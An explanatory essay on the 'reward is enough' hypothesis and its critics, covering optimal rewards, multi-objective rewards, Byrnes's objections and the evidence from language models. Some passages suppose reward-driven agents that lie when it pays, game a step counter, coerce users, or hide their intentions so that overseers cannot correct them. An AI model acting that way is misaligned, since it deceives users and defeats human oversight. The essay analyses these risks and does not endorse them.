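A small, well-chosen summary of the agent's past takes much less storage. The inverse-recency bonus in the foraging worlds, for example, needs only 45 numbers. But to choose such a summary, the designer has to know which facts about the past matter to the goal.

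## Whether maximising one reward is enough for intelligence

A reward can express a goal perfectly without ensuring that any agent could become intelligent enough to achieve it. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021), by four researchers at DeepMind, proposes that pursuing reward would itself produce this intelligence, and that intelligence and its associated abilities "can be understood as subserving the maximisation of reward". Satinder Singh had helped to define the optimal reward problem, and Richard Sutton, another of the four, had proposed the reward hypothesis. The paper distinguishes its reward-is-enough hypothesis, which concerns the abilities an agent gains as it pursues any one goal, from Sutton's older hypothesis.

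### Simple rewards in rich environments

"Reward is enough" gives the example of a squirrel whose only reward is relief from hunger. To stay fed, it has to recognise good nuts, handle them, decide where to hide them and remember the places. It may also have to bluff so that other squirrels don't steal the nuts. Another example is a kitchen robot whose reward is cleanliness, perhaps as judged by an occasional human inspection. The robot has to tell dirty utensils from clean ones, and it will do better if it can predict the next mess from a conversation or persuade children to make less mess.

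The argument behind both examples is that a natural environment is so complex that an agent can earn a lot of reward only by using many abilities. The behaviour that earns the most reward must therefore include those abilities, even though nobody rewarded the agent separately for seeing, remembering or talking. For example, an agent that understands a shout of "danger" avoids harm, and one that can negotiate for food eats more.

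Silver and colleagues treat social skill in the same way, with other agents as part of the environment. An agent that maximises reward therefore has a reason to learn how its particular opponent plays, whereas game theorists usually look for an equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is to play each option a third of the time, which breaks even on average against anyone. If an opponent plays rock half of the time and the other two a quarter of the time each, always choosing paper does better, winning half of the rounds and losing a quarter. The agent also has a reason to vary its play again if the opponent catches on.

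"Reward is enough" also argues that the choice of reward matters little. An agent that earns 1 for each round pebble it collects might have to understand tides, drive vehicles, persuade people to help or found a company. The paper excludes writing a separate reward for each ability, which would be an easy way to make the hypothesis true. Sorg's theorem showed that a suitable reward can dictate almost any behaviour, so producing each ability with its own reward would prove very little.

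However, a rich environment favours an ability only if the agent has time to benefit from it. Suppose the pebble collector can gather 100 pebbles a day by hand, or spend 200 days learning to run a quarry and then produce 1,000 a day. Over a life of 1,000 days, learning brings in 800,000 pebbles instead of 100,000. If the collector lives for 222 days or fewer, it should not start learning. An agent that lives forever but has a discount factor of 0.98 per day should not start either, because discounting reduces the quarry's output to less than 2% of its value by the time production begins.

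The paper's best evidence comes from board games. DeepMind's program AlphaZero received no reward until the end of a game, then 1 for a win or −1 for a loss. From this it learned openings, attack and defence, and how to balance influence and territory in Go, skills that researchers had found hard to combine in one program. The same algorithm learned different skills in chess. But games like these have fixed rules, and a program can play them as often as its computers allow. Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, concede that such agents did not move from simulations with precisely defined rewards to open-ended real-world problems.

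Silver and colleagues don't guarantee how much experience an agent would need to learn, and they accept that learning will fail in some environments. They also don't claim that an agent can start with no prior knowledge. For example, a newborn gazelle may have to run from a lion before it has had any chance to learn about lions.

### Compatibility with optimal rewards

The foraging experiments seem to contradict the hypothesis. When the worms were hidden, the agent needed a reward for novelty as well as one for eating.

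Most of the conflict disappears because the two theories make different assumptions about the agent. The optimal reward problem takes the agent's faults as given, whereas Silver and colleagues don't specify the agent, but have in mind one that is good at maximising reward, "perhaps using as-yet-undiscovered algorithms". The foraging agent, with its faulty model, is far from that. An unbounded agent gains nothing from a reward other than the fitness-based one, so the two theories agree more closely as agents improve.

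Silver and colleagues accept that every real agent has limited memory and computing time. They also cite the 2010 article by Singh and colleagues for the point that an agent's internal reward may serve the design goal even when it differs from that goal. They suggest that the pursuit of fitness may explain a baby's brain, and that learning from an intrinsic reward may explain how that brain becomes an adult's. On this view, a designer could judge an agent only by how many pebbles it collects, while the agent also received a reward for visiting new beaches.

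This makes the theories consistent, but it weakens the claim that one reward is enough, because someone has to find the reward for visiting new beaches. If the designer must first run a search as long as the one by Zheng and colleagues, much of the difficulty has moved from the learner to the choice of its reward. Since a single score, fitness, guided the whole search, one could still say that one reward was enough, but only for the search and the agent together. The new agent learns quickly only because the search has already found a reward that helps it do so.

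Some disagreement remains about how much the choice of reward matters. Silver and colleagues expect many different rewards to produce similar abilities, whereas in Hungry-Thirsty, fitness peaked sharply at one particular penalty for thirst. These claims concern different outcomes, ability and fitness. A pebble collector and a kitchen robot may both learn to see, move and plan, but only the kitchen robot learns to clean the kitchen, so a designer who wants a clean kitchen has to choose the reward carefully even if almost any reward would produce an intelligent agent.

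### One number or several

In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) accept that maximising reward may explain intelligence but deny that the reward can be a single number. They would give an agent a list of rewards, one for each objective.

Vamplew and colleagues base part of their case on biology. Evolution optimises only reproductive fitness, but the animals it produces pursue food, water, company and sex, with no overall objective. The appetite for salt alone involves taste receptors, signals from the gut and sensors that monitor the blood. An animal must respond to pain immediately but can put off eating for hours. The brain releases dopamine when a reward is better than expected, so dopamine signals an error in prediction and is not a universal reward signal. Vamplew and colleagues accept that one region of the brain may convert different goods into a common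 currency, but they add that the conversion keeps changing, since food is worth more to a hungry animal.

A changing exchange rate is compatible with a scalar reward if the reward can depend on the animal's state. In Hungry-Thirsty, a single number per step was enough for the agent to eat and drink, because that number depended on both drives. The biological evidence therefore counts against one simple reward, such as the squirrel's hunger, and much less against a scalar that combines many drives. Vamplew and colleagues would describe such a scalar as hard-coded to achieve several objectives, and that description seems right.

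They also object to combining objectives in advance. Some good compromises are not the best under any set of weights, one of the known limits on what a scalar reward can express. Even when suitable weights exist, they may change. Suppose a robot can make 10 deliveries a day with 10 kWh of electricity, or 7 deliveries with 4 kWh. If its reward is 1 per delivery minus 0.2 per kWh, the faster plan is worth 8 and the slower one 6.2. If the owner then quadruples the penalty for electricity, the plans are worth 2 and 3.8, so the robot should slow down. A robot that has learned about deliveries and electricity separately can work this out immediately, but one that has stored only the totals of 8 and 6.2 has to learn again.

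Silver and colleagues can answer that an agent may learn from more than its reward, for instance by predicting its observations. A robot that can read its electricity meter could keep the two estimates separate and still maximise one number. This works for changes in things the robot already observes. It doesn't help if the owner starts to care about noise and the robot has no microphone, but neither would a list of rewards that leaves out noise.

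Vamplew and colleagues grant that a scalar reward can produce simple communication, but they doubt that it can produce the way people talk, because a speaker may want to persuade a listener without losing the listener's trust. A long-term reward can cover both aims, though the agent will be honest only while honesty brings more discounted reward than lying. Suppose a lie brings a reward of 3 now and ends a partnership that brings 1 on every step. Honesty is worth 10 with a discount factor of 0.9, so the agent tells the truth, but only 2 with a discount factor of 0.5, so the agent lies.

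Vamplew and colleagues argue that a single reward would be dangerous even if it were enough for intelligence. For example, a program that trades a household's green electricity might submit bluff bids if they raised its reward. They compare an agent rewarded for collecting pebbles to the well-known thought experiment in which a superintelligent machine enslaves humanity to make paperclips. They propose that an agent learn a policy for each way of weighing its objectives, so that an overseer can review the results and switch policies. If a parrot flew into an automated factory and such an agent had never weighed an animal's safety against production, it could recognise its uncertainty and ask a person or shut down.

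The hypothesis is about what produces intelligence, so the danger of a reward doesn't count against it. As practical advice, the argument is partly persuasive. Separate objectives make it easier to see why an agent acted as it did and to change its priorities without retraining it. But they don't help when the designer forgets an objective, such as avoiding lava. Vamplew and colleagues also admit that a superintelligent agent might deceive its overseers, and that their method guarantees nothing if it does.

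### Whether the hypothesis can fail

A critic in TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) calls the hypothesis "so vague as to be almost meaningless" and complains that Silver and colleagues offer no specific evidence and keep pointing out that known solutions are consistent with their view. One can easily find some reward that an ability might serve. And if an agent fails to become intelligent, a defender can always blame a weak learner or an environment that is too simple.

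The best reply is that the paper also makes a conjecture about learning that researchers could test. They could choose a learner, an environment and several simple rewards in advance, list the abilities that the environment requires, and check whether those abilities appear under most of the rewards. If stronger learners in richer environments stopped gaining new abilities, or if each new ability needed its own reward, that would be evidence against the conjecture. AlphaZero passed a modest test of this kind when it moved from Go to chess.

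Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*, likens the hypothesis to behaviourism, the school of psychology that explained behaviour by past reinforcement and avoided talk of inner states. Silver and colleagues had already addressed this comparison, arguing that a reinforcement learner, unlike an animal as behaviourists described it, may build and use internal states such as memories and models.

### Evolution, built-in structure and separate signals

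Steve Byrnes (2021), in another essay called *Reward is not enough*, argues that Silver and colleagues blur evolution over many generations with learning within one lifetime. If evolution counts as a learner that maximises fitness, then reward was obviously enough to produce perception and language, since people have both. Byrnes finds the claim that an animal could learn all this from one reward within its own life much more interesting, but thinks it is mostly false because brains also contain inborn circuits and parts that learn by prediction.

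Silver and colleagues count innate knowledge as part of the agent, whether it comes from evolution or a designer. They expect learning to matter more as environments become richer. An early human might have been born in the Arctic or in Africa, and no brain could hold in advance everything that both lives might require. This reply is fair, but animals are still weak evidence for what reward can do by itself, since every animal is born with the results of evolution's search.

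Byrnes's main objection is that different parts of one agent may need different rewards. A young songbird has to learn how to sing, so a better song should earn more reward. It also has to divide its time between practising and looking for food. Practice is most useful while the song is bad, so a worse song should make practising more rewarding. If the quality of the song is q, between 0 and 1, these signals could be q and 1 − q. Their sum is always 1, so a bird that received only the sum would learn nothing about how to sing. According to Byrnes, evolution solved this with separate signals for the part of the brain that controls the song and the part that allocates time.

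A commenter replied that evolution had only taken a shortcut, and that a bird with a large brain and plenty of time could discover that practice leads to reward later. A designer could also use a single reward for improvement. A bird whose song quality rose from 0.2 to 0.3 would receive a reward of 0.1, and a bird that had mastered its song would receive nothing for further practice. Both replies show that one reward could work in principle, but the first requires a much stronger learner and the second requires a reward that suits a weak one, as the optimal reward framework predicts.

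Byrnes's other example is a camper called Ned, who wakes to see a huge spider running towards him. If his brain responds by changing every connection in whatever direction makes such alarms rarer, Ned might learn to camp somewhere else, but he might also learn not to notice spiders. Byrnes therefore thinks perception has to learn from accuracy instead of reward. Being harmed by a spider he overlooked could teach Ned to notice them again, but that correction may come too late, and it never comes if the alarm itself was the only thing that lowered his reward.

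Silver and colleagues allow an agent to learn by predicting its observations, as long as this helps it earn more reward. Byrnes says he has little disagreement with them if they meant a more sophisticated form of reinforcement learning, though he didn't get that impression from the paper. Silver and colleagues need reward only as the measure of success, while Byrnes's examples show that it may be a bad training signal for some parts of the agent. Training an agent with reward also doesn't necessarily make it want reward, as Turner argues in *Reward is not the optimization target*.

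### Rewards from the world, adjusted by users

By 2025, Silver and Sutton were more concerned with where an agent's rewards should come from. Developers often train language models on people's judgements of the models' answers. A rater might score a cake recipe without baking it, so the model could never discover a good recipe that raters underestimate. Silver and Sutton prefer "grounded" rewards, which measure the effects of an action. For example, the person who eats the cake can report how it tastes, and an agent that teaches a language can use its students' exam results.

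They still mention the argument that a single reward of this kind might produce broad intelligence, but acknowledge that such a reward doesn't seem to give users a general-purpose assistant they can steer. They therefore suggest using a neural network to combine many signals into one number according to what the user wants, and adjusting the combination with the user's feedback.

Suppose a fitness assistant's daily reward is the user's steps divided by 10,000, plus hours of sleep divided by 8. A day with 20,000 steps and 4 hours of sleep scores 2.5, while a day with 10,000 steps and 8 hours of sleep scores 2. If the user complains of exhaustion, the network might triple the weight on sleep. The first day would then score 3.5 and the second 4, so the assistant should start to encourage rest.

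This is an optimal reward problem, with the user's satisfaction as fitness and the weighted signals as the agent's reward. Silver and Sutton note the connection in a footnote that describes the combined signals as an intrinsic reward for maximising human feedback. Their assistant needs its users to keep choosing a good reward for it.

Byrnes's *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025) describes ways the fitness assistant might go wrong, such as attaching the user's step counter to a paint shaker or forcing the user to exercise all day. Users could correct a weak agent that did this. But a capable planner would foresee that correction would obstruct its current goal, and it might hide its intentions until nobody could stop it.

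Silver and Sutton think that users can often correct a bad reward in small steps, before an agent turns all of the Earth's resources into paperclips. They compare this to how people set goals for each other and revise them when someone exploits them, and they admit that nothing guarantees perfect alignment. Their answer is reasonable for mistakes that users notice in time, but it includes no particular safeguard against an agent that has a reason to keep users from noticing.

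### Evidence from language models

Language models gained broad abilities by predicting human text, before developers trained them further by reinforcement. This shows that a different method can produce many of the same abilities, but it doesn't refute the hypothesis, because reward could be enough for intelligence without being necessary. Silver and colleagues argued in 2021 that prediction gives an agent no principle for choosing actions, and that imitation may not lead far beyond what people already do. For example, a large record of squirrels collecting nuts is unlikely to show how to build a nut harvester.

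Silver and Sutton's leading example of learning from experience is AlphaProof, a program that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It began with about a hundred thousand formal proofs by human mathematicians, then generated a hundred million more by reinforcement learning, while a formal proof system checked its work. Silver and Sutton also cite the Chinese company DeepSeek, which reports that its model developed advanced problem-solving methods when given the right incentives. Both systems learned from human data first, so the results suggest that reward can take a system well beyond its examples but don't show what reward can do alone.

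That first stage matters because an agent learns little if it never earns the reward. Suppose a proof takes 20 correct steps, with 1,000 options at each. An agent that guesses at random succeeds once in 10⁶⁰ attempts. If earlier training lets it choose each step correctly half the time, it succeeds about once in a million attempts. If it chooses correctly 90% of the time, it succeeds in 12% of attempts. Silver and Sutton themselves observe that human data reduced the need for exploration.

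Byrnes estimated in 2025 that language models owed their capabilities overwhelmingly to text prediction, though he thought the contribution of reinforcement learning was growing. To measure how much each contributes, researchers would have to train similar models with and without human text, using the same amount of computation.

After interviewing Sutton about whether language models are a dead end, Dwarkesh Patel said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that he considers imitation a kind of reinforcement learning in which each episode lasts for one token (a word or part of a word). On this definition, language models would support the hypothesis, but the hypothesis would also become harder to refute. The definition also ignores whether an agent's actions have consequences for what it encounters next, which matters to Silver and colleagues. When a model predicts the next word of an existing text, its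 guess doesn't affect what comes next.

Patel also thinks that imitation can help models learn from the real world, and he compares human data to fossil fuels, which will run out but were still worth using. Some developers are adding further signals. Microsoft describes a method in which a model writes a reflection on what went wrong, tries again, and then learns to produce its successful second attempts directly. The reflection gives the model information that a low score alone could not. This fits Byrnes's view that learners need more than reward, though Silver and colleagues also allow such extra signals.

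Sutton and Silver have since started separate companies to pursue learning from experience. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton says that language models represent roughly a quarter of intelligence. His company, Oak Lab, aims to build agents that never stop learning, because he and Javed believe the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator. Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 (Kahn, 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence adds six ‘cofounders’*). It has hired Junhyuk Oh, who worked on the discovered learning rules, to run its reinforcement learning.

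Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* states that Ineffable will use no pre-training and no human data. Sequoia is an investor, so its optimism is weak evidence that the plan will work, but the plan is close to a direct test of the 2021 conjecture that maximising reward is enough for intelligence. A broadly capable agent trained this way would be strong evidence for the conjecture. A failure would be harder to interpret, because Silver and colleagues never specified how good the learner must be or how much experience it would need.
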